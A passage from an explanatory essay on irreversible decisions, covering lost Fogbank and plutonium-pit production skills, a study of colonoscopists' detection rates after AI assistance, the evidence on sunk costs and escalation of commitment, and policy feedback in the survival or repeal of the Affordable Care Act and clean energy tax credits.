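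The original workers had not understood the impurity's role, so the new plant might still have failed even if they had written down everything they knew. The old process relied on the impurity, which nobody had chosen, and an apparent improvement removed it. The letters program similarly worked only because the payments file happened to list the oldest pensioners first.

GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. The NNSA spent $22 million on fixing production, $23 million on returning to the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant ready during the delay, including maintaining its technicians' skills. The new Fogbank plant cost a further $50 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*. For comparison, the whole W76 programme had a budget of about $3.1 billion in 2009.

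The NNSA did regain the ability to make Fogbank. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it reported successful production from spring 2008. The Center reads GAO's report as evidence of terrible management rather than a lack of expertise, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico likewise concludes that the work only needed more emphasis. GAO's account gives them some support, since the late opening of the plant matched the programme's delay almost exactly. But the NNSA had planned those two years because it no longer knew how to make the material. Better management would probably have shortened the search for the missing impurity, but the search would still have been necessary.

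### Plutonium pits

Fogbank's makers left few records, but the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which produced most of the plutonium cores, or pits, in today's American warheads, left many. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of the plant's reports, laboratory notebooks and welding procedures in a Denver vault. They cover production from 1952 to 1989.

Even so, restarting has been slow. The NNSA announced in October 2024 that Los Alamos had completed the first pit for the new W87-1 warhead, 35 years after Rocky Flats stopped. In between, Los Alamos had made only a small number of pits for another warhead.

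Lost skill explains only part of this, since governments also changed their minds about how many pits they wanted. Safety was another obstacle to reversal. The Center for Public Integrity reported in *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* that a pause in plutonium work at Los Alamos, which officials had expected to be brief, had lasted nearly four years in parts of the building. An internal estimate from 2013 put the lost productivity at up to $1.36 million a day.

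### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

People can also lose a skill while still doing the job every day. This is a particular worry when AI takes over part of the work, because performance may look fine until somebody switches the AI off.

The most prominent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on.

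The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
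| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In Scientific American, the physician Robert Wachter said the results suggest that even highly skilled professionals might get worse as they come to depend on AI.

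But the doctors' working conditions changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), suggested that this heavier workload could explain the decline. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates saw the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had been unusually high by chance.

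Examinations with AI found adenomas 25.3% of the time (last row of the table), compared with the original 28.4%, although the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors. If doctors had only become worse at working without AI, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as the original. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered the rates both with and without AI. Or the doctors may have become less attentive in general, and the AI may have made up for only part of this.

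The doctors were not out of practice either, since they did almost half of their examinations in the second period without AI, and three months is a short time to forget a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused because they were used to having help. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using AI during colonoscopy, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support.

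The distinction matters for reversibility because a doctor who has stopped concentrating may recover in a week, whereas one who no longer recognises a flat adenoma might need retraining. The researchers did not permanently remove the AI and measure what happened next, so their results can't distinguish these cases. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination was practically unchanged, and these are the adenomas that matter most for preventing cancer. The study is a good reason to run a proper trial, but weak evidence that AI had permanently damaged anyone's skills.

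### Is rebuilding easier than inventing?

People who restart a process know it can work, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept is a large advantage over its inventors. Soviet scientists knew from the American example that a plutonium bomb was feasible, so they could concentrate on one design instead of pursuing several. After the United States had shown that a hydrogen bomb was possible, three of the next four countries to build one progressed from the atomic bomb faster than the Americans had.

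Newcomers can also achieve a lot with public information. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about bomb design to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. They succeeded (Nautilus, *How three students designed an atomic bomb*), but they did not have to build the bomb. Iraq later bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras suitable for a weapons programme, and its scientists drew up at least five designs, but by 1991 it still had no finished practical design. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that its main weakness was a lack of skilled people.

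Rebuilding is probably easier than inventing in most cases. But a manager deciding whether to stop a process needs to compare the effort that restarting it would take with the effort they expect at the time they stop it. A restart can be much easier than the original invention and still take far more work than anyone planned for.

Knowing that something is possible can even make this worse. The NNSA abandoned its substitute for Fogbank because it had made Fogbank before. Its recent refurbishment of another warhead, the W87, had run more than $300 million over its expected cost and about two years late, partly because the agency was restarting production that had decayed. The agency warned in its own review of that programme that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

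### Keeping a skill alive

The surest way to keep the ability to make something is to keep making it, at least in small amounts. A small production line gives newcomers someone to learn from and quickly shows when something is missing. The NNSA learned even from limited work at the Fogbank pilot plant that certain techniques strongly affected product quality.

Keeping a skill in practice can cost more than it saves. Keeping the W76 assembly plant ready for a year cost $24 million. At that rate, three years on standby would have cost more than all the extra spending on Fogbank. A pilot plant with a few machines would have been much cheaper to run, but GAO gives no figure for it. An organisation might reasonably let a skill lapse if it is unlikely to need the skill again or can wait several years to recover it, but it should expect the quoted restart cost to go out of date.

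Practice also doesn't guarantee that a skill will last. The Polish doctors kept practising without AI, and their detection rate still fell, but the centres had data that revealed the fall. A hospital that tracks its results separately for days without AI can spot a decline early, whatever the cause, even if the decline doesn't show in its overall rate.

Good records help too, especially records of what went wrong. A recipe describes the batch that worked and may not mention the temperature at which earlier batches cracked. Los Alamos investigators found that the new faults in Fogbank resembled problems the original team had noted, which gave them a starting point.

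Written instructions still leave a lot to the reader's judgment. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe a warhead whose makers had to remove all the oxide from a metal surface before bonding another layer to it. Even how they clamped the part could change how fast the oxide came off. They tried several instruments for judging when the surface was ready, but none worked as well as a person watching for it to turn shiny and then slightly hazy. A manual can include that description, but a new worker would still need to see a few surfaces turn hazy, preferably beside someone who can tell when the haze has gone too far.

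## Sunk costs and escalation of commitment

The makers of Fogbank struggled to resume production because they had lost a skill. People can also stay on a failing course when they know exactly how to leave it, because leaving would mean giving up what they have already invested.

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can recover. The sunk cost effect occurs when a sunk cost influences a choice that should depend only on future consequences. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) give the example of a man who wants to sit through a football game in a blizzard because he paid $12 for his ticket. His friend, who won a ticket in a radio contest, would rather stay at home.

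Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action that one chose oneself. Sunk costs can contribute to it, but so can a wish to prove that the original choice was right.

Sometimes, however, carrying on is the better option. If a half-built bridge needs another £5 million and will be worth £20 million, the county should finish it, even if it has already spent £40 million. The case for finishing or stopping the IRS's modernisation effort likewise depended on how much more the work would cost and what it would achieve, not on the $2 billion the agency had spent by 2024.

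### How sensible decisions can add up to a loss

Suppose a firm is building a stock-control system that will be worth £10 million when finished and nothing before then. The firm spends £4 million a year on it. The manager ignores sunk costs and continues only if the estimated cost of finishing is less than £10 million, but every estimate is half the true cost.

| Time | Spent so far | Estimated cost to finish | True cost to finish |
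|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £0 | £8m | £16m |
| After one year | £4m | £6m | £12m |
| After two years | £8m | £4m | £8m |
| After three years | £12m | £2m | £4m |

On these estimates the manager is right to continue every time, and the case for continuing gets stronger each year. The firm finishes after four years, having spent £16 million on something worth £10 million. Repeated underestimates are enough to cause this loss, without any sunk cost effect.

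After two years, even the manager's own figures show that the project will lose money overall, since the £8 million spent and the £4 million to come make £12 million for a £10 million system. Finishing is still right, because it buys that system for another £4 million. It would be right even if the manager knew that the true figure was £8 million. The costly mistakes were starting the project and continuing after the first year.

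More generally, let V be the value of the finished system, R the true cost of finishing it and f the fraction of that cost that the manager sees. The manager continues whenever

f × R < V, or R < V / f

If f is one half and V is £10 million, the manager will start any project that truly costs less than £20 million, and could lose almost £10 million on it.

The manager did have a warning, because spending £4 million in the first year reduced the estimated cost of finishing by only £2 million. At that rate, the remaining £6 million of work would cost another £12 million, more than the system is worth. Past spending can therefore be useful evidence about future costs, although here it was evidence for stopping.

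People who want a project to survive can exploit this. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to get plants under construction before opponents could challenge them. By then, the executive reasoned, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody sensible would stop the work. Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, but the plan could also work on rational officials, because a nearly finished plant costs less to complete.

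In 1981, when Congress was reviewing the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project, Senator Denton argued that ending it after investing $1.1 billion would mishandle taxpayers' money. His argument was based only on past spending. He may have had other motives, and public projects often gain constituencies that defend them.

### Theatre tickets and an unfinished aircraft

Arkes and Blumer ran an experiment at a university theatre to test whether sunk costs affect real behaviour. The seller randomly charged the first 60 season-ticket customers either the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. They left out six people who had come as couples, then counted the tickets that the others used.

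Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those with the small discount and 3.29 for those with the large one. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ reliably.

This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and price had no significant effect over the whole season. The early difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction. The size of the discount also made almost no difference, although people who paid $8 had a much smaller sunk cost than people who paid $13.

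A questionnaire produced a far larger effect. Students imagined running a company that had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar could not detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the research funds on finishing their own plane. Only 10 of 60 other students would have spent $1 million to develop the same kind of plane from scratch against the same rival.

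The students may have been influenced partly by how close the plane was to completion. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) note in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* that researchers have often confused the sunk cost effect with a desire to finish things. Arkes and Blumer did check whether students had rejected the new project because a $1 million plane sounded shoddy. They raised its price to $10 million, and again 10 out of 60 agreed. But these students had to approve ten times as much new spending, so the comparison was no longer like for like.

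Arkes and Blumer suggest that people continue because stopping would mean admitting waste. When they asked students to choose between two identical ready meals that had cost $3 and $5, 66 had no preference, 21 chose the $5 meal and 2 chose the $3 one. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three later studies of waste avoidance and replicated two.

Prospect theory, a model of how people judge gains and losses, offers another explanation. It assumes that each extra pound lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of losing £x million and the pleasure of gaining it are both √x. A bet costs £1 million and has a 10% chance of paying £10 million.

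- A newcomer has a 10% chance of gaining £9 million and a 90% chance of losing £1 million. The bet scores 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, so the newcomer refuses.
- Someone who has already lost £9 million scores −3 by stopping. The bet gives a 10% chance of breaking even and a 90% chance of having lost £10 million, which scores −0.9 × √10, or about −2.85. This person accepts.

The bet is the same, but the second person is still counting the old loss.

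### Does being responsible make it worse?

In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked business students to imagine managing a company's money. Some chose which of two product divisions would receive an extra $10 million, and others were told that someone else had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either done well or kept losing money. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students gave the chosen division the most when they had picked it themselves and it had kept losing money.

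Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers repeated Staw's experiment with 365 Polish speakers, a sample about 50% larger than his (Economics and Business Review, 2021). Participants gave more money to divisions that had done well. Responsibility made no detectable difference, whether the division had succeeded or failed.

The replication omitted one step of Staw's experiment, in which he asked the responsible students to briefly justify their first choice in writing. Writing the justification may have strengthened their commitment. If the effect depends on that step, it applies much less widely than people usually assume.

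Other studies have also had mixed results. In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) found little sign of escalation in seven comparisons involving marketing decisions. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), partly supported Staw's result.

### How large is the sunk cost effect?

The evidence that past spending matters is stronger than the evidence about responsibility. Roth and colleagues combined 100 results from research published between 1976 and 2013 and found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.63). With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person with high sunk costs would lean more towards the paid-for option than a randomly chosen person with low or no sunk costs about 64% of the time.

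The average sunk cost effect was 0.58 for decisions about using something already paid for and 0.44 for decisions about continuing a project, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* (Wang and Keil) found a large effect across 20 experiments. The effect was stronger for information technology projects, which is discouraging for projects like the new billing system.

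These averages may be too high if researchers tended not to publish studies that found no effect. Roth and colleagues calculated that it would take 148 missing studies with no effect to bring the average down to 0.2. That is reassuring, but the calculation doesn't correct for exaggerated effects in the published studies. The results also varied widely. In a field experiment in Zambia, for example, the price households paid for a water purifier did not affect how much they used it.

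Most of the experiments used imaginary scenarios, and people may act differently when they actually invest. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the usual effect in hypothetical scenarios but the reverse in an investment task, where people who had made a larger first investment were less likely to continue. However, *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports that people persisted more after putting in effort, even when stopping would waste nothing. Sunk costs seem to affect companies too. UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions* describes research by Guenzel, which found that sunk costs influenced how often publicly held firms later sold their acquisitions.

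### Can it make sense to honour sunk costs?

One defence of escalation is that people who give up easily look unreliable. Umphres (2020) tested this in four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults. Observers rated decision makers who escalated after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who did not. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. So a manager may have a good personal reason to continue a failing project, but the firm pays for it. If a board rewards persistence, managers will probably continue projects that the board would rather stop.

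Sunk costs can also help people keep resolutions. Someone who expects to skip the gym might buy an annual membership to motivate themselves to go. This can work only while they still care about the expense, and Roth and colleagues found that the effect on using paid-for things weakened with time. The theatre customers had stopped responding to the price by the second half of the season. A monthly fee might therefore work better than an annual one. For decisions about whether to continue a project, though, a long delay was associated with a stronger effect, so a firm can't count on its managers to care less about an old investment as time passes.

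The third defence is that past investment carries information. If a colleague has put three years into a design, a newcomer may reasonably guess that the colleague saw something good in it. This doesn't explain the early difference in theatre attendance, because the seller set the prices at random. But it can mislead researchers who only observe behaviour. Diners still waiting for a table after an hour are mostly those keenest on the meal, so they may be less likely to leave than new arrivals, even if nobody cares about the time already lost. Ott, Masset and colleagues argue in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* (2022) that this kind of selection can account for apparent sunk cost effects in an earlier study of humans, mice and rats.

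### Stopping rules set in advance

A stopping rule states, before work begins, what result would end the project. The people who write it have not yet spent anything and don't have to admit a failure.

A rule that limits total spending can end a project just when completing it has become worthwhile. If the firm with the stock-control system had promised to stop once the expected total cost went above £10 million, it would have stopped after two years and lost £8 million, whereas finishing lost £6 million.

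The firm would have done better with a rule that tested progress early. For instance, it could have agreed to stop unless the first £4 million reduced the estimated cost of finishing by at least £3 million. The project would have failed this test after one year, limiting the loss to £4 million.

Rules like this are hard to write when nobody knows what will change. Doerflinger (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, explains that planning a specific action makes people more likely to take it at the critical moment, but that such planning is difficult when circumstances are unpredictable. Doerflinger suggests planning to think carefully at that moment instead, though this is a hypothesis rather than an established remedy. The firm's rule would then trigger a full review rather than end the project automatically. This is more flexible, but it gives the project's supporters another chance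 to argue for it. Even a strict rule is only useful if people keep to it, and TSB departed from its own testing plan to meet a deadline.

### Letting somebody else decide

Another remedy is to have a different person decide whether to continue. *Vicarious entrapment* cites several studies in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested the idea in a working organisation and found conditional support. But if responsibility matters as little as Białek and colleagues found, replacing the decision maker will often achieve little.

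Arkes and Blumer's aircraft scenario suggests that an outsider might be less inclined to escalate. When they described the company as somebody else's, 37 of 58 students (64%) still wanted to finish the plane, compared with 85% of those who imagined running the company themselves. But only 2 of 37 would have started the plane from scratch, so most of the effect remained.

A new decision-maker's opinion of a project may matter more than their lack of responsibility for starting it. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) found in *Preference-based escalation* that people who preferred the original choice but had not made it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. A firm that hands a failing project to a deputy who is enthusiastic about it should therefore expect little improvement.

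Two other remedies have done poorly. In Arkes and Blumer's tests, students who had learned about sunk costs in an economics course were no better at ignoring them than other students. A 1992 study by Simonson and Staw suggested that making people accountable for their decisions could help, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a 2021 attempt that failed to reproduce the effect.

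An outside reviewer also lacks the team's knowledge of the work and may have to rely on its estimates. The reviewer of the stock-control system would have approved it every year if the team had reported only the cost of finishing. A reviewer who also asked for the previous year's estimate and the amount spent since then would have seen the problem after the first £4 million.

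## Policy feedback, critical junctures and political ratchets

New governments often keep programmes that they campaigned against, even though in many parliaments they can repeal an ordinary law with one majority vote. They keep them because the programmes have changed who lobbies, who votes and what people expect, an effect that political scientists call policy feedback. The pressure that keeps managers loyal to their own failing projects should not affect a new government, because it has no reason to justify its predecessor's spending.

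### How a programme gains defenders

Suppose a government gives 50,000 taxpayers who live in old stone houses £1,000 each a year towards heating. The scheme costs £50 million a year, or £2 for each of the country's 25 million taxpayers. Before the first payment, a minister could cancel it with a short announcement.

Within a year, the residents have built the grant into their budgets, and an office with its own director processes their claims. Local heating firms have hired fitters. By the third year, the residents have an association that knows which members of parliament won their seats narrowly. Repeal would save a typical taxpayer £2, too little to lobby for, but it would cost each resident £1,000.

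The grant also raises the price of stone houses. A buyer who expects it to last forever and discounts future money at 5% a year would pay up to £1,000 / 0.05 = £20,000 extra for one. The economist Gordon Tullock called this a transitional gains trap. The original owners made the gain, and later buyers would lose £20,000 from repeal even though the scheme never made them richer.

Reformers then change what they propose. A party that once wanted to abolish the grant may offer to freeze it, and someone who would rather spend the money on insulation has to find other funding.

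Suppose ministers create 500 such schemes for 500 different groups, until every taxpayer belongs to one. Everyone pays £1,000 a year in tax and gets £1,000 back, so taxpayers as a whole lose the cost of running 500 offices. But each association still gains by defending its own scheme. Ministers could easily have cancelled any of the schemes in its first month, and each added only £2 a year to a taxpayer's bill.

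### Why pensions are hard to replace

Many state pensions are pay-as-you-go, so this year's workers pay for this year's pensioners. If each worker contributes £3,000 a year, the government could close the scheme after one year by refunding £3,000 to each of them. After forty years, if workers' ages are evenly spread, the average worker has contributed for twenty years and paid in £60,000, all of which has gone to earlier pensioners. A government that wants workers to save for themselves instead must ask them to pay twice, once for their own retirement and once for the pensions it has already promised.

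The political scientist Paul Pierson used this problem in his 1994 book *Dismantling the Welfare State?* to help explain why Margaret Thatcher's government could sharply cut a British earnings-related pension that had started only in 1978. The American Social Security system, which had paid monthly pensions since 1940, kept its basic structure under Ronald Reagan. George W. Bush's plan to move part of it into individual accounts failed in Congress in 2005.

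### Increasing returns in politics

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) argued that the self-reinforcing processes Arthur had modelled in technology markets are especially common in politics, for four reasons.

- Political action is collective. Joining a campaign is worthwhile only if many others join, so established parties and associations have a large advantage over new ones.
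- Political rules bind everyone. An unhappy customer can try another shop, but a citizen cannot opt out of a tax law. People train, invest and organise around the rules, which makes abandoning them more expensive.
- Winners can use their authority to rewrite the rules in their own favour.
- Politics is hard to understand. Prices and profits quickly reveal many business mistakes, whereas voters may never learn which policy caused a problem.

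Pierson also answered Liebowitz and Margolis, who had argued that investors can profit by correcting a bad path. A politician facing an election in two years would bear the trouble of switching, while a successor would enjoy most of the benefit. Politicians may even deliberately make their own policies hard to change because they expect their rivals to take office.

Governments do have one advantage over markets, because they can order everyone to switch together. Pierson's example is Britain's move to metric units, though he considers it a modest case because switching was fairly easy. His argument explains why old policies tend to last, but it is much less useful for predicting which ones will end.

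### Critical junctures

At the start of some paths, leaders could easily have chosen a different one. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. A researcher who claims to have found one must say which institution it affected, because a crisis that transforms a country's parties may leave its courts unchanged. The period must also be short compared with the time over which its consequences unfold. A decade might count if the outcome appears a century later, but not if it appears one year later.

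A critical juncture does not have to end in change. A period in which leaders seriously considered several options and then restored the old arrangement still counts, and leaving out such near misses would bias any study of why institutions change.

Capoccia and Kelemen also object to explaining political origins as an accumulation of small accidents. In Arthur's example, drivers on an island settle on a side of the road by chance, but in Europe rulers often chose the side. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French practice across much of the continent.

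A critical juncture is a period when people have unusual freedom to choose. A tipping point reached through slow pressure is not one, because nobody had that freedom at any stage. Much cumulative irreversibility develops through such slow pressure. For example, nobody could name the month in which the heating grants became too difficult to abolish.

### Do crises leave governments permanently larger?

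Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman noticed in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961) that British public spending had risen in steps. It was roughly an eighth of national output before the First World War and about a quarter in the 1920s, and it rose again with the Second World War. They suggested that what voters consider a tolerable tax burden limits spending in normal times, but that a war makes people accept higher taxes. Afterwards people are used to paying them, so the government can spend the money on something else. Peacock and Wiseman called this a displacement effect.

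The economic historian Robert Higgs made a broader argument about the United States in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), covering the government's powers as well as its budget. In a crisis, he argued, officials take on new powers, and afterwards they give up many of them but not all. For example, in 1943 Congress required employers to withhold income tax from wages, and they still do.

A ratchet like this is easy to miss because each reversal can look large. Suppose each of five crises raises public spending by 20 percentage points of national output, and the government later reverses 80% of each rise. Four points remain each time, so spending is 20 points higher after all five crises.

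Later tests gave the theory mixed support. Karen Rasler and William Thompson (1985) examined long records from Britain, the United States, France and Japan. They found that global wars tended to raise spending and taxes permanently, while smaller wars mostly did not. Dick Durevall and Magnus Henrekson, in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure* (2011), found evidence of a ratchet in Britain but none in Sweden.

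It is hard to separate the after-effects of a crisis from the effects of later events. American federal spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, but by 1948 it was back to about 11%. It then climbed again with the Korean War and the Cold War. Comparing only 1940 with 1955 would therefore suggest a ratchet from the Second World War, although most of the increase between those years came after 1948. Higgs's version fits this case better than a theory about spending alone, because the mass income tax stayed in place when spending fell.

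### The health law that survived

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 expanded Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and subsidised private insurance for others. Republicans in Congress voted dozens of times to repeal all or part of it while President Obama could veto the result. By 2017 they controlled the presidency and both chambers.

By then, about 20 million people had gained insurance. Hospitals had fewer unpaid bills, and some Republican governors had accepted federal money to expand Medicaid. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the House's repeal bill would leave 23 million more people uninsured by 2026. In July the Senate rejected a last, narrower bill by 51 votes to 49, with three Republicans voting against it. By Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, this was a critical juncture that left the old arrangement in place.

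Feedback explains part of this result, but it had not made the law popular. Most polls had found more opponents than supporters until repeal became a real possibility, when opinion turned in the law's favour. That December, Congress did remove one part of the law, the penalty for going uninsured, which had cost people money, but it kept the subsidies.

### The clean energy credits that did not protect themselves

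The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric vehicles and factories. Its supporters hoped that local jobs and investment would make it hard to repeal, even for Republicans. In *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act’s clean energy*, Mihan and Fankhauser (2025) identified 32 Republican representatives who might oppose full repeal.

Congress cut the credits back that July anyway. According to Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex*, 14 Republicans still in Congress had signed a letter asking the Speaker to preserve the credits, and all 14 voted for the House package that would repeal them. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) and the second part of that analysis.

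| Credit | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Ended it for vehicles bought after September 2025 |
| Home solar panels and efficiency | Ended it after 2025 |
| New wind and solar plants | Ended it unless construction starts by 4 July 2026 or the plant produces power before 2028 |
| Other new zero-emission plants | Kept it in full if construction starts before 2033, with limits on foreign involvement |
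| Existing nuclear plants | Kept it, with similar limits |
| Making clean energy parts | Kept it with tighter rules that cut its cost by about half |
| Hydrogen | Moved the deadline for starting construction from the end of 2032 to the end of 2027 |
| Carbon capture | Kept it, and raised it for carbon that companies reuse |
| Clean fuels | Extended it from 2027 to 2029 |

The law also rescinded most of the grant and loan programmes. But *Glass Half Full* (Bermel, 2026) estimates that 74% of the new clean generating capacity expected by 2035 under the earlier policies will still be built. This is encouraging for emissions, but it doesn't measure how much of the policy survived, because companies would have built some of those plants without any credits.

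The result can therefore be read in two ways. Social Europe's *When Ideology Trumps Economic Interests* emphasises that green lobbies only delayed the end of the wind and solar credits. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group that opposes the subsidies, sees the same delay as evidence of how firmly the subsidies are entrenched. The House first proposed giving projects 60 days to start construction, and the final law gave them a year.

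One possible reason voters didn't defend the credits more strongly is that living near a new project seems not to have increased the credit they gave President Biden. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, surveyed 5,026 adults in 2024 and measured how far they lived from new projects. People in the nearest fifth were six or seven percentage points more likely to have noticed a project than people in the farthest fifth of the same state. But they were no more likely to hold Biden responsible for such investments, and the survey was large enough to rule out an effect above about seven points. Governors received the most credit, and they had commented on more of the new factories than the White House had.

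In the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, Bergquist and Shepherd found no gain for the Democratic presidential candidate in 2024 in counties with new clean energy factories. Local leaders near two battery plants, one still being built in Michigan and one open in Kentucky, told them that the money was already in place and that losing federal incentives would not matter. In December 2025, Ford announced that it would shift both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many workers at the Kentucky plant.

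Some evidence suggests that the federal credits changed public opinion. Balkir (2026), in *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions*, compared similar fossil-fuel areas and found that support for state renewable energy requirements rose by five percentage points more where the credits were larger. The rise was about ten points among moderate Republicans. These findings are compatible with the survey by Gazmararian and colleagues, because people can come to like wind farms without knowing which politicians paid for them. But a mild preference for renewable energy puts little pressure on a member of Congress whose party wants a different vote.

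The votes on the two repeal attempts were also more similar than their outcomes suggest. Three Republican senators voted against their party in July 2017, and three did so in July 2025. The party held 52 seats in 2017 and 53 in 2025, and the extra seat produced a tie that the vice president could break. The 2025 bill contained large tax cuts that nearly all Republicans wanted, so a senator who liked the energy credits had to weigh them against the rest of the bill.

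### Policies that weaken themselves, and rules that change without repeal

Feedback can also turn people against a policy. Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver call this self-undermining feedback in *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015). This can happen when a law harms well-organised groups in ways its designers did not expect.

In 1988 Congress passed a law to protect older Americans from very large medical bills, and charged better-off pensioners up to $800 in the first year to pay for it. The charge took effect before most of the benefits, and many of those paying already had similar insurance from former employers. Social Security had helped make older people a powerful constituency, and their protests led Congress to repeal most of the law the following year.

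An institution can also change a great deal without anyone repealing it. Kathleen Thelen developed this idea with Wolfgang Streeck and later with James Mahoney, and they distinguish several kinds of gradual change.

| Kind of change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layering | Legislators add new rules beside old ones | Tax breaks for private pensions grow up beside a state pension |
| Drift | The rule stays the same while conditions change | A minimum wage stays fixed while prices rise |
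| Conversion | People use an old rule for a new purpose | A German law of 1897 meant to strengthen craftsmen later supports training that unions value |
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | A new voting system replaces the old one |

Mahoney and Thelen expect layering and drift where defenders of the old rules are strong enough to block repeal. The American federal minimum wage is a clear case of drift. It stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2025, while inflation reduced what it could buy by about a third without any legislator having to vote for a cut. A stepwise check would not catch this decline because there was no step to examine.

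### When small measures become entrenched

Concentrated benefits help protect a policy from repeal, but they also have to continue. Nearly 488,000 people claimed the credit for new electric vehicles in 2023, and the average credit of $6,709 was a large and fairly obvious benefit. But repeal took nothing from people who had already bought a car, and most future buyers did not yet know they would want the credit. Someone with subsidised health insurance, by contrast, would lose the subsidy if it were repealed. The 2025 law also kept the older credits for power plants whose construction had begun before 2025, so their owners had less reason to defend the credits for companies that came later.

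A programme needs to gain defenders quickly, before the first serious attempt at repeal. Bergquist and Shepherd found that before the two battery plants opened, much of their workforce had yet to be hired, while residents who opposed the projects already lived nearby. In Marshall, Michigan, three of these opponents won seats on the township board in 2024.

On a Heatmap podcast, Gazmararian discussed the trade-off between taking credit for a policy and making it last. A president who puts their name on every factory helps voters see where the money came from, but also gives the other party a reason to attack the policy.

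Veto points are stages where somebody can block a change, such as a second chamber or a president's signature. They protect whatever is already law, including a repeal once it has passed. Most of the Republican lawmakers whom a solar industry campaign group targeted lost their seats in the November 2026 elections, according to Canary Media's *Solar PAC got revenge on clean energy’s enemies in Congress*. The group may have chosen seats that were already vulnerable, so its influence is unclear. PBS News' *Democrats plan to challenge Trump’s fossil fuel agenda and push clean energy* (2026) reports that some Democrats will promote clean energy when they take control of Congress in January, but that President Trump promises to use the veto aggressively. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, far more than the bare majority that cut the clean energy credits.

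### Do sunset clauses work?

A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a set date unless legislators renew it. Supporters then have to find a majority to keep it, whereas normally opponents would have to find one to end it.

An expiry date can make a policy much easier to end. In 2021 Congress temporarily increased the Affordable Care Act's subsidies for private health insurance, and it later extended the increase to the end of 2025. About 22 million people were receiving the extra money by then, but Congress let it expire, even after a 43-day government shutdown in which renewal was the main dispute. The law's supporters had stopped its repeal in 2017, but they could not get the increase renewed.

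Other temporary measures have lasted. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were due to expire in 2005, and Congress made fourteen of them permanent. Congress has also revived measures soon after they expired. Several home energy credits ended in 2021, and the Inflation Reduction Act restored them the next year.

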